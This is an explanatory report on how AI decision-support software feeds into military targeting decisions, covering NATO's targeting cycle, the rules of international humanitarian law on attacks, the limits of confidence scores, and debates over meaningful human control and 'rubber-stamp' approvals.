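# Keeping human judgement over the use of force as military AI takes on more complex tasks

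## What do AI decision-support systems do in decisions to use force?

A military decision-support system is software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations for a decision they still make. Armed forces use these systems for many purposes, most of them routine, such as stocking spare parts, scheduling aircraft and moving troops. This section covers their role in use-of-force decisions, which are decisions closely tied to the time, place or object of an attack. Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), people remain responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful, however much of the preparation a computer has done.

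*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees and gradually built more specialist knowledge into them. Developers have since moved towards training systems on large amounts of data, which lets the software take on tasks for which nobody could write out the rules. The paper also argues that "AI" is too broad a word to support general verdicts. That is a fair point in this field, because a program that finds trucks in drone video raises quite different problems from one that proposes which house to bomb. It therefore makes sense to start with the decision and see where each kind of program is used.

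### Who decides, and how fast

The order to strike a planned target comes after a chain of other decisions. NATO's published doctrine for joint targeting, *AJP-3.9* (2021), describes one version of this chain, though national procedures differ in detail. At the political level, the North Atlantic Council, in which the member governments sit, approves the rules of engagement and the "target sets", broad groups of things that together perform some function for the enemy. At the strategic level, the alliance's supreme commander turns these decisions into military direction. At the operational level, the commander of a joint task force decides which particular targets would advance the campaign and in what order. At the tactical level, the air, land and naval commands plan and carry out the missions. NATO delegates authority to approve an attack as far down this chain as is reasonable, but targets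 it classes as sensitive need review at the strategic or national level.

How long all this takes depends on the target. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that the staff already knows about and has validated in advance, and it may take weeks or months. Some of these attacks have a fixed hour. Others are "on call", which means that the staff has planned the action and waits for the target to show itself. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or that somebody manages to locate, too late for that process, and it normally runs within the current 24 hours of operations. Air defence crews may have only seconds. (Close combat and self-defence fall outside the doctrine altogether.)

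In dynamic targeting, staff must still develop, validate and prioritise an unexpected target, as they would in the longer process. NATO notes that the resources for this work have to be found while the operation is running.

### One building, from raw data to strike

In a hypothetical case, a two-storey warehouse stands on the edge of a town, in an area where an opposing army moves rockets by road. The warehouse passes through all six phases of NATO's targeting cycle.

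In the first phase, the task force commander sets objectives, one of which is to cut the supply of rockets. Wargaming or simulation software might inform the choice of objectives. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, judged in mid-2025 that such use was more an aspiration than a reality and expected most current and near-term uses to be in the later phases.

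The warehouse first appears in the second phase, target development. Satellites photograph the district, drones film the roads, and intercept stations collect phone signals. A detection program marks moving vehicles in the video. A recognition program labels some of them as military trucks, and a tracking program follows those to the warehouse over several nights. A fusion program, which correlates data from different sources, then finds that phones carried in the trucks had earlier been near a launch site. An intelligence analyst now has reason to open a file on the building. To meet NATO's basic standard, the file must cover identification, location, function, significance and description. The warehouse goes onto a list of candidates, where a program may rank it against several hundred others.

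Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the file on each candidate target, and a validation board decides whether the building belongs on the target list, on a restricted list with conditions attached, or on the no-strike list. The task force commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. If the file also shows a bakery on the ground floor, the building has both a military and a civilian use, and the board must decide whether it is a military objective before anyone weighs the likely harm to the people who work and shop there. Even if the building is placed on the target list, NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

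In the third phase, specialists choose a weapon and estimate its effects. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how the estimate of civilian harm typically works. A user enters the type of weapon, how it will be delivered, the type of target, and the presence and distance of civilians, and the program returns a score. In many armed forces, staff must seek approval from a higher commander if the score is above a set threshold. The program's output can therefore affect who makes the decision as well as what they decide. If out-of-date data on the bakery make the score too low, the case may never reach the senior officer who would have asked about it.

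In the fourth phase, the commander approves a prioritised list of targets, which NATO treats as a formal order to engage. Legal advisers can guide the commander, who remains responsible for the decision. In the fifth phase, an air command plans the mission, perhaps with software that matches aircraft and bombs to targets. The people carrying it out look for positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is a valid military objective, because circumstances may have changed. For example, trucks may have emptied a warehouse two days earlier. In the sixth phase, after the strike, analysts compare images from before and after, assess the damage and any civilian casualties, and recommend whether to attack again. Software can also help with this assessment.

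When the file on the warehouse reaches the commander, it may contain the work of half a dozen programs, none of which the commander has watched run. In a dynamic case, the trucks pull into an unknown warehouse at two in the afternoon and will probably leave by three, so the same file has to be ready within the hour. Software is most useful under this time pressure, but people also have the least time to look at what it produced.

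### How the software arrives at an answer

Older decision-support software follows rules that people wrote. Holland Michel's example is a program that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. The program applies one formula, so the same inputs always give the same result. Nobody can write a comparable formula for recognising a military truck that is partly under a tree and seen from above at dusk.

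Machine learning avoids this problem by using examples. Developers collect training data, in this case thousands of images in which people have marked and named the vehicles. The program labels the images, and the training procedure compares each label with the human one and adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring later labels closer. After enough rounds the result, called a model, can label new images by how closely they match patterns in the training data. The same approach works on radar returns, intercepted speech or patterns of phone use. Large language models, which developers train on text, can summarise reports, draft briefings and answer questions in ordinary language, and Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing which munition to use against a given target.

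A model of this kind usually attaches a confidence score to its output, which estimates how likely that output is to be correct. If the developers have calibrated the model well, about 85 of every 100 objects that it labels "military truck" with a score of 85% will be military trucks, provided that conditions resemble those of the test. In another season, or against an enemy who has started using bakery vans, the score can stay at 85% while the true rate drops. The score also applies only to the question that the developers trained the model to answer. A score of 85% for "military truck" does not estimate the chance that the warehouse holds rockets, let alone the chance that an attack on it would be lawful.

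### Describing, predicting, prescribing

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort these systems into three types by what they mainly produce. Descriptive systems collect, organise and present information, such as a record that eleven trucks stopped at a warehouse over five nights. Predictive systems estimate something not yet known, such as whether the warehouse will still be in use on Thursday, or how many people a given bomb would kill. Prescriptive systems recommend an action, such as striking the warehouse at three in the morning, from the north, with a particular weapon. One product may do all three, so the labels fit outputs better than whole systems.

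The distinction is useful because people have to check each type of output differently. An analyst can often check a description against the video. A prediction can't yet be checked against events, so the analyst has to ask about the method and its past record. A recommendation is harder still to check, because it combines descriptions and predictions with somebody's choice of what to aim for. The program that proposed three in the morning had to weigh the chance of destroying the rockets against the risk to aircrew and to the neighbours asleep next door, and a designer or an earlier user decided how much weight each would get. The ICRC, in its observations on Holland Michel's report, singles out tools that recommend courses of action or make predictions as needing particular caution.

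Systems that only describe a situation can also influence decisions to use force. A program that sorts video and shows an analyst the twenty most suspicious buildings largely determines which buildings anyone will look at that day, even though it recommends nothing. Blanchard and Bruun make this point about software that ranks targets, and it also applies to software that only filters information.

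### Why armed forces want them

The most concrete reason to use these systems is the quantity of data. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video by 2019. An analyst watching for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 2,000 years to see it all. Without software, most of that video goes unwatched, including footage of the rockets and of the children who play behind the warehouse.

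Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting, so AI tools that reduce the need for analysts affect most of the process. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC also names speed as one of the main benefits that armed forces expect. Commanders value it because the side that decides faster can act first. Holland Michel reports estimates that the time needed to find, recognise and analyse a target could fall from hours to minutes, and the time for some shorter tasks from minutes to seconds. He also cites an experiment, published in 2003, in which a planning tool cut the time for working out a course of action from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

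The last reason is the hope of greater precision and less civilian harm. Software does not get tired during a long shift. It could map hospitals and water mains to help estimate civilian harm, alert troops to civilians nearby, recognise protective emblems such as the red cross, or help choose a weapon that would avoid damaging nearby homes. The ICRC accepts that careful use of these systems could help armed forces comply with IHL.

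These aims can conflict. Time saved in analysis could be used to take a second look at the bakery or to strike more targets per day. The ICRC points out that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Commanders, not the software, decide how to use the time.

### Where support shades into autonomy

Diplomats have spent far more time on autonomous weapon systems than on decision support. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI (some people count landmines), and it operates only during the attack, whereas decision-support software can be used at any stage, from setting objectives to assessing damage. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the main difference is how an error leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian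 as a fighter attacks unless something stops it, but the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

That person is the safeguard, so the distinction depends on what the person does. With some equipment, a setting determines whether a person makes the decision. The American Patriot air defence system uses the same radar and missiles in manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and in automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

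The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon can also blur without any change of setting. An officer might receive forty proposed strikes in a shift and approve every one after a glance at the score. If the officer were removed and the software connected directly to the weapons, the same forty buildings would be destroyed. On paper the first arrangement is decision support and the second is an autonomous weapon, but the result is the same for the people inside the buildings. In the first case the officer's approval is nominal, because it is given without assessing whether the attack is lawful. The ICRC calls such a person a "human rubber stamp", and people's known tendency to rely on a machine's output even against other evidence makes it easy to slip into this role. Holland Michel expects the risk to grow as developers merge separate steps into one product, because the user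 can then only accept or refuse a finished plan. For the same reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues are uneasy about the word "support", which assumes that the software strengthens the person's part in the decision.

Commanders have always approved files that they could not have compiled themselves, and trusting photo interpreters was not considered rubber-stamping. A general could also ask an interpreter why a shadow was a launcher and not a crane, and judge the answer. It is much less certain that an officer can do anything similar with a trained model's output in the time an operation allows. Even an officer who approves strikes too readily can still refuse one, and a court or a superior can still question that officer.

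So having a person at the end of the process does little by itself to make the decision to attack theirs. They also need enough information, enough time and enough freedom to say no. Keeping human judgement over the use of force depends on whether armed forces can still provide these as they hand the software more complex tasks.

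## What must a person decide and verify before an attack?

How much information and time an officer needs before an attack depends on what the officer has to decide. The main written source of the rules on attacks is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. It defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the same rules govern a planned raid on a depot and a hurried strike on a launcher that has just fired.

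Every rule depends partly on facts, such as what a building contains and who is near it, and software can supply many of these. Every rule also requires an evaluation, which is a decision about whether the facts meet a legal standard. The warehouse with the suspected rockets and the ground-floor bakery raises both factual and evaluative questions at each step.

### Is the building a military objective?

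Article 52 of the Protocol limits attacks to military objectives and sets two conditions for an object to count as one. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warehouse full of rockets would normally meet both conditions, but it would probably meet neither two days later if the army had moved the rockets out and had no plan to return.

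Software can count the trucks, match the phones in them to a launch site and estimate the chance that the crates hold rockets. But the traffic might look much the same if the army were collecting bread for a garrison. Even an analyst who knew the cargo was bread would still have to decide whether feeding soldiers from a town bakery is an "effective contribution to military action". More video would not help, because the question is how to interpret Article 52.

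The article also requires a planner who is in doubt to presume that the enemy is not using a house, school, place of worship or other normally civilian object for military action. This presumption plainly covers the house next door to the warehouse, but may not cover the warehouse itself. Article 51 also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. If a program marks six buildings across a district, the planner must therefore justify attacking each of them and may not bomb the district as a whole.

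### Who is a civilian, and what happens in doubt?

The Protocol defines civilians as people who belong neither to the armed forces nor to certain groups that fight alongside them. When in doubt, the attacker must consider a person a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A few soldiers in a crowd of civilians do not make the crowd a lawful target.

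The treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. The best-known judicial answer comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), a judgement of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Prosecutors accused Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, of running a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. The judges held that an attacker may target a person only when it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and the information available, that the person is a combatant. They named clothing, activity, age and sex among the factors to consider, but set no numerical threshold.

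A tracking program might record that a man rode in one of the trucks on four nights and phoned a known fighter. Those facts alone don't establish whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICTY described direct participation as acts of war that are likely, by their nature or purpose, to cause actual harm to enemy personnel or equipment. A civilian who drives rockets to a launcher in action fits that description much better than one who moves crates between two distant depots, but the program records a truck journey in both cases.

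### Verification and precautions

Article 57 of the Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection and that no other provision forbids attacking it. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Attacks that may affect the civilian population require an effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit one.

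These precautions are duties, so a commander cannot skip them when they are inconvenient. In an inventory of the precautions published in the ICRC's journal, Queguiner describes them as obligations on the attacker, limited by what is feasible.

Computers are well suited to much of the supporting work. A weapon-effects program can compare dozens of combinations of bomb, fuse and angle far faster than a planner can. But a person has to check what the comparison assumes. If the program estimates how many people are present from the bakery's opening hours, an attack at three in the morning will look safest, even though bakers are often at work by then. A person also has to ask whether bombing the trucks on an empty stretch of road would give a "similar" advantage, because a list that ranks targets by military value alone will not identify that alternative.

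### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol prohibit an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, alone or in combination. According to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre that publishes a guide to the law, the ICRC counts both direct and indirect harm. On that view, a planner who expects to destroy the bakery must consider the people who would go without bread as well as those the blast would reach.

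The ICTY put this assessment after the verification of the target. This order is practical because planners do not know what harm to expect until they have chosen a weapon, an hour and an angle of attack. They must still take precautions when the expected harm is not excessive relative to the military advantage. If a smaller bomb would destroy the rockets equally well and kill fewer people, Article 57 calls for using it where feasible.

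A program can estimate how many people will be inside, how far fragments will travel, and how likely the bomb is to destroy the rockets. The commander has to judge how much the loss of these rockets would matter to the fighting, and whether the expected deaths are excessive in comparison.

### Cancelling or suspending the attack

Even after an attack is approved, Article 57 of the Protocol requires the attacker to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection or that the expected harm would be excessive. Unlike the clause on verification, this one is not limited to those who plan or decide on an attack, so it can also apply to the pilot who sees a queue forming outside the bakery.

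Software that keeps watching the building could help a lot by raising an alarm when people arrive. The alarm is useful only if it reaches a person or triggers a procedure that can still stop the bomb. Someone must then decide whether twelve people in a queue change the assessment or the approved estimate already allowed for them.

### Which states do these rules bind?

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. These states are still subject to customary international law, which comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

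Most of the rules on attack are customary. The ICRC's study of customary law includes distinction and the exception for civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. The ICTY found that the prohibitions on attacking civilians and on indiscriminate attacks are custom in all armed conflicts, whether between states or within one. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, reached the same conclusion about proportionality. They also record that France voted against Article 51 when states negotiated the Protocol because France thought the "very complexity" of the paragraph on indiscriminate attacks would hamper defence against an invader. France later ratified the Protocol without a reservation to that provision.

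The duty to take precautions is also customary law, and a 1907 Hague convention already required naval commanders to limit the harm to a town when they had to fire on military targets inside it. The rule on doubt is less settled. Until July 2023, the US Department of Defense denied in its law-of-war manual that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. It then revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

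The United States' and Israel's lack of ratification affects the exact wording of their obligations more than the substance. Both must still distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, take feasible precautions and refrain from disproportionate attacks.

### What "feasible" and "reasonable" ask of a commander

Several states, including the United Kingdom, have defined feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC acknowledges in its legal casebook that the meaning of "feasible" remains controversial in many cases. It lists factors that affect feasibility, including the importance of the target, the urgency of destroying it, and the range of the available weapons.

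On this definition, the law requires more of forces with greater capabilities. A search through a week of drone video for signs of children might take analysts days and a program minutes. A force that has a reliable program for this will find it hard to call the search impracticable. The reason for any time pressure also matters. If the trucks will leave in an hour, the staff must do what it can in that time. If the warehouse will still be in use on Thursday, it is hard to see how the staff could plead lack of time merely because it had set itself a daily quota of targets.

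The law judges the decision from the position of the person who made it. CCDCOE describes the proportionality standard as that of a reasonable military commander acting in good faith on the information reasonably available from all sources at the time. In *Galić*, the ICTY similarly asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

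A commander's decision is therefore not judged in hindsight. If a family had been sheltering unseen in the warehouse cellar, their deaths would not make the attack unlawful, provided the commander had done everything feasible to find out who was there. A commander who checked nothing has still failed in the duty to verify, even if the attack happened to hit an occupied rocket store.

The phrase "all sources" matters for decision support because a program's output is only one source. If the program reports no civilians but live video shows children behind the building, the commander has both pieces of information. The commander's knowledge of the program also counts. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) recommends that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. An officer who knows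 that developers tested a detector only in summer has a reason to distrust it in snow. If nobody told the officer, the question is whether a reasonable commander would have asked.

Courts decide a narrower question than planners do. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, distinguishes how the law is applied during combat from how it is applied in prosecutions and reparation claims, and argues that the two have been diverging. *Galić* is a clear example. A planner who doubts whether a man is a civilian must treat him as one. At a later criminal trial, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person could have believed the man was a combatant, and that the attacker acted intentionally or recklessly, not just negligently. An acquittal is therefore poor evidence that the checking was adequate, and armed forces that train their staff only to avoid conviction are training them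 to a lower standard than Article 57 requires.

### A 95% score for "in military uniform"

A drone films a man outside the warehouse, and a recognition program labels him "in military uniform" with a score of 95%. Even if the score is well calibrated, the program will be wrong about roughly one in 20 people it gives this label and score.

For the other 380 the label is correct, and it still leaves most of the legal questions open:

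- **Whose uniform is it?** He may be a soldier of a neutral state, a police officer or a civilian in an army-surplus jacket. Police officers are generally civilians unless the state has made their force part of its armed forces, in which case the Protocol requires it to notify the other side.
- **Is he a combatant?** Military medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces and wear uniform, but they are not combatants.
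- **Is he still in the fight?** An attacker may not target a soldier who is surrendering, is already a captive or is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. A pilot parachuting from a stricken aircraft is protected on the way down and a paratrooper is not, though both are in uniform.
- **Who is standing near him?** The score covers one figure in the picture. It carries no information about the people in the bakery.
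- **Is there a less harmful way to gain the same advantage?** A different weapon, an hour's delay or another target might do.
- **Is it still true?** He may have walked inside since the camera passed, and a different man may be standing there.

A low score, like a high one, does not settle whether someone is a lawful target. Under the Protocol, fighters who cannot always distinguish themselves from civilians keep combatant status if they carry their arms openly when they engage and as they deploy in view of the enemy. A civilian in a T-shirt is also a lawful target while he is firing a mortar. This is why the judges in *Galić* treated clothing as one factor among several.

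More classifiers would help with some of these questions, but their errors would accumulate. If software answered five factual questions, each correctly 95% of the time and with independent errors, it would get all five right in about 77% of cases. Even in those cases, someone would still have to decide whether the expected harm was excessive.

### Does the law itself require a human to decide?

The ICRC's 2025 submission to the United Nations argues that IHL requires people to determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful. Machines may perform technical tasks, but "it is not the system itself that must comply with the law". Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, base the same view on responsibility. They argue that humans must exercise the judgement because the parties to a conflict, who must comply with the law and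 answer for violations, are ultimately human beings. On this view, a program's output can inform the decision but must not replace it.

The wording of Article 57 gives the ICRC's claim some support, since "those who plan or decide upon an attack" most naturally means people. The claim fits less well with Article 48, which addresses "the Parties to the conflict", and with the clause on cancelling an attack, which names nobody.

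Jensen (2020), an American law professor, takes the contrary view of autonomous weapons in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require human judgement to complete it. He suggests that weapon systems may in future perform that analysis at least as well as people. He also cites state practice, noting that governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons without agreeing that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. The United Kingdom told one of these meetings in 2019 that nobody had produced clear empirical evidence that existing law was inadequate. It said that human control lay in safeguards throughout a weapon's life, from development to use.

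Jensen quotes Masahiro Kurosaki, who attributes the human-centred reading to the law's history. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, only people could have done the analysis, so the drafters had no reason to say that people must do it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues against the related assumption that machines can never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and compassion.

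Jensen has good grounds for saying that states have not agreed on a human requirement. This lack of agreement is weaker support for the conclusion that the law contains no such requirement, because governments can disagree about what a treaty they have already accepted requires. The drafters did not forbid machines from deciding, but that settles little either, because they did not contemplate the possibility.

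For decision-support systems, Jensen's position and the ICRC's are closer than they first appear. Jensen's argument excuses the human only if the full analysis takes place, and software that detects uniforms or estimates blast damage does only part of it. If an officer approves a strike based on such an output and nobody assesses the rest, the attacker has breached Article 57 under either position. The two disagree about a system that could carry out the entire assessment, including proportionality, more reliably than a trained staff. Jensen would let an armed force rely on it, whereas the ICRC would still require a person to make the determination. As software takes on more of the assessment, that case becomes harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

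### Can proportionality be calculated?

Much of this disagreement is about whether a program could work out what is "excessive". Zhou and Greipl say it could not. In their view, AI performs well on tasks with a clear goal that developers can express mathematically, such as deciding where to position forces, but the evaluations that IHL requires are too complex and contextual to convert into formulas or numerical values.

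Parts of the assessment can be expressed in numbers. Suppose three bakers and four neighbours would be in range of the night attack on the warehouse, and each baker has a 30% chance of dying and each neighbour 10%. The expected number of deaths is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3. If the building holds 40 rockets and the bomb has an 80% chance of destroying each one, the expected number of rockets destroyed is 32. These are ordinary estimates, and a planner is better off having them.

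To get from there to a verdict, a program needs an exchange rate between civilian deaths and rockets. It could call the attack excessive when expected civilian deaths exceed *w* times the number of rockets destroyed, where *w* is the number of deaths that destroying one rocket is held to justify. If *w* is 0.05, the limit is 1.6 deaths and the program approves the attack, but if *w* is 0.03, the limit is just under one death and the program rejects it. The Protocol doesn't give a value for *w*. A single value wouldn't suit all rockets either, since 40 rockets due to be fired at a city tonight matter far more than 40 that have no launcher. The formula also leaves out the injured, the ruined bakery and the town's bread, each of which would need its own rate.

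A defender of calculation can reply that commanders already apply such rates without stating them. Two officers with the same file may reach opposite decisions, and nobody can inspect the weights they used. A written value of *w* would at least be applied consistently and be open to challenge. On similar grounds, some lawyers have proposed that commanders could set cautious limits on civilian harm in advance and have a machine apply them.

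The reply is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but it does not show that the machine made the evaluation. A person chose *w*, perhaps months earlier and without knowing about this building. The legal test concerns the advantage expected from a particular attack, so a value fixed in advance is sound only as far as someone checks that it suits that attack.

For several years, American forces used a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", to decide when a strike had to go to a more senior commander. With a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to kill nine civilians to destroy one old army truck would have stayed with a junior commander, who would still have had to recognise it as excessive. The cut-off was not meant as a legal limit, but critics warned that staff could come to read it as an allowance. The Pentagon had dropped it from its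 doctrine by 2018.

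## What makes human control or judgement meaningful?

The rules on attack set out what an attacker must assess, but they do not specify how much of the assessment a person must do for the decision to count as their own. For more than a decade, most of the argument over this has centred on the phrase "meaningful human control". Campaigners coined it for autonomous weapons, diplomats have reworded it several times, and researchers now also apply it to decision-support software.

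### From a campaign demand to a UN text

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article of Protocol I on reviewing new weapons. In 2013, as Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, Moyes called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons and wanted the effort to centre on "meaningful human control over individual attacks". On a natural reading, control is not "meaningful" if a person presses a button whenever a light comes on, and it does not extend to "individual attacks" if a person approves a whole campaign and leaves the machine to choose the targets. Article 36 explained little beyond that at first.

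By 2014 "meaningful human control" was central to talks under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The convention's expert group on autonomous weapons later dropped the phrase, and Wood suggests this was probably because some states thought it had become too political. The group replaced it with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which was still in its *Rolling Text* (2025) that December. "Context-appropriate" allowed for the view that a ship's missile defences and a raid on a town need different amounts of human attention.

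The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to states the following week. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and a specification of how people exercise them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep the four practical measures that the July draft attached to this requirement. After the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

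States also read the agreed words differently. A United Nations transcript from the day of adoption records Türkiye's statement that "control and human judgment" creates no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia said a week later that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. In November, American and Russian opposition kept the convention's members from agreeing to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

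The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that sets no minimum. In the passages that Wood quotes, the directive requires autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give transparent feedback on their status, and to have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Judgement is a weaker requirement than control in one respect, because an officer can exercise judgement in deciding to launch a missile and have no control over it a second later.

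Both the directive and the UN report are about weapons. A stand-alone program that ranks warehouses for a targeting staff does not engage targets, so it falls outside both texts' definitions of an autonomous weapon. An officer who relies on its ranking can therefore apply these texts only by analogy. The directive does cover software built into a weapon to point out targets to its crew, because it also governs semi-autonomous weapons.

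Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that decision-support software is comparable to air defence systems. People formally remain the decision-makers in both, but Bode found that the complexity and speed of air defence equipment left operators with little real control. In Bode's account, human agency is what matters, defined as the capacity to understand the context, deliberate, and act on the decision in a way that ensures responsibility. Decision-support software may affect that capacity more widely than a weapon does, because staff use it for part of their reasoning at many stages, long before anybody approves an attack.

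### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 two philosophers at Delft, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, noted that policy-makers and designers still lacked a detailed theory of "meaningful human control", and proposed one. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu explain it, people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that recognises and responds to reasons. Unlike a sleepwalker at the wheel, a driver who would have braked for a child meets both conditions.

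Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into two conditions for control over a machine. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The system here includes the people and procedures as well as the software. One way to test for tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the result changes. If the bakers in the warehouse start their shift at two in the morning, a recommendation to strike at three should change. If the program has no input for people inside the building, its recommendation won't change, and the system fails the condition unless someone later in the process corrects it.

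The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. The condition isn't met when understanding and responsibility belong to different people. For example, an engineer may know when the model goes wrong but have no say in attacks, while the commander responsible for them can't tell a good output from a bad one.

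Wood objects that tracking asks for too much. His example is an office thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, but a colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous is coming for a meeting that day. The thermostat has failed to respond to the owner's most important reason. Wood says that the owner still controlled it and simply forgot a duty. In the same way, he argues, commanders can control a weapon that nobody can recall after launch if they limit its targets and the conditions of its use beforehand. He calls such weapons "will-extending", in contrast to "will-offloading" systems.

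The objection works for thermostats because everybody knows what a thermostat doesn't respond to. A commander may not know that a ranking program doesn't account for the bakery, and then "forgot a duty" poorly describes what went wrong. So prior limits give control only to someone who already understands the system, and that understanding is most of what tracing requires.

Wood's distinction also implies that decision-support software may take over more of the decision than an autonomous weapon does, even when a human makes the final call. An autonomous weapon sent against a radar that an officer has picked out carries out the officer's choice, while a program that proposes which house to bomb makes part of the choice itself.

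### Twenty seconds at a screen

Suppose a major on the night shift receives a recommendation at 02:40 to bomb a warehouse at 03:00. The screen shows a still image, the words "rocket store, 85%", the name of a bomb and an estimate of 0.4 civilian deaths. She approves the strike twenty seconds later.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier literature reviews to list the features that definitions of meaningful human control share. These are trained operators with clear information and the means and time to intervene, well-tested and predictable equipment, and a framework of accountability that covers the equipment's whole life. Together with the accounts above, these features suggest that the person at the screen needs five things: information, understanding, time, authority to refuse, and responsibility.

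The major has little information, because her screen does not mention a bakery. She also understands the program poorly, because she does not know that it relies on the bakery's opening hours and has therefore left out the three bakers, who would raise the estimate to 1.3. An adult reading about 240 words a minute needs the full twenty seconds to read the 80 words, which leaves her no time to think about them.

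The operator has a button marked "refuse", but she may not have the authority to use it. If she must explain every refusal to a colonel in writing but can approve without explanation, she will soon learn to approve. The log records her name either way, so she carries the responsibility, but without the other four conditions, that mainly gives investigators someone to blame.

More of one of these doesn't make up for a lack of another. If the file omits the bakery, spending an hour with it won't tell the major that the bakery is there. But she can do some of the work before the moment of approval. She might have read the full file that afternoon, asked an analyst how anyone knew what was in the trucks, found out how the program counts people, and ordered the staff to hold the strike if anyone was in the bakery. At 02:40 she would look at live video of a dark, empty shop and approve. The log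 would still record twenty seconds, so an inspector who audits only approval times would treat this decision the same as the uninformed one.

All the accounts accept the major's approval if she did the afternoon's work. If she did none of it and nobody else examined the bakery, they all reject her approval, and the attacker has also failed in the legal duty to verify. They disagree about a case in between, which is probably common, where a validation board and a legal adviser reviewed everything on Monday, including the bakers, but the major knows only that the board said yes.

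Tracking and tracing can both hold, because the arrangement as a whole responded to the bakers, and the head of the board understands the system and answers for the result. The major's ignorance is then no objection, provided somebody would notice if something had changed since Monday. The arrangement does worse on Bode's test, because the person who authorises the attack has not deliberated, and Bode warns against turning staff into cogs. Under Article 36's original wording, much depends on whether the board approved this attack or only the target. The American directive would be hard to apply even by analogy, since twenty seconds might well be an "appropriate" amount of judgement once a board has approved the target.

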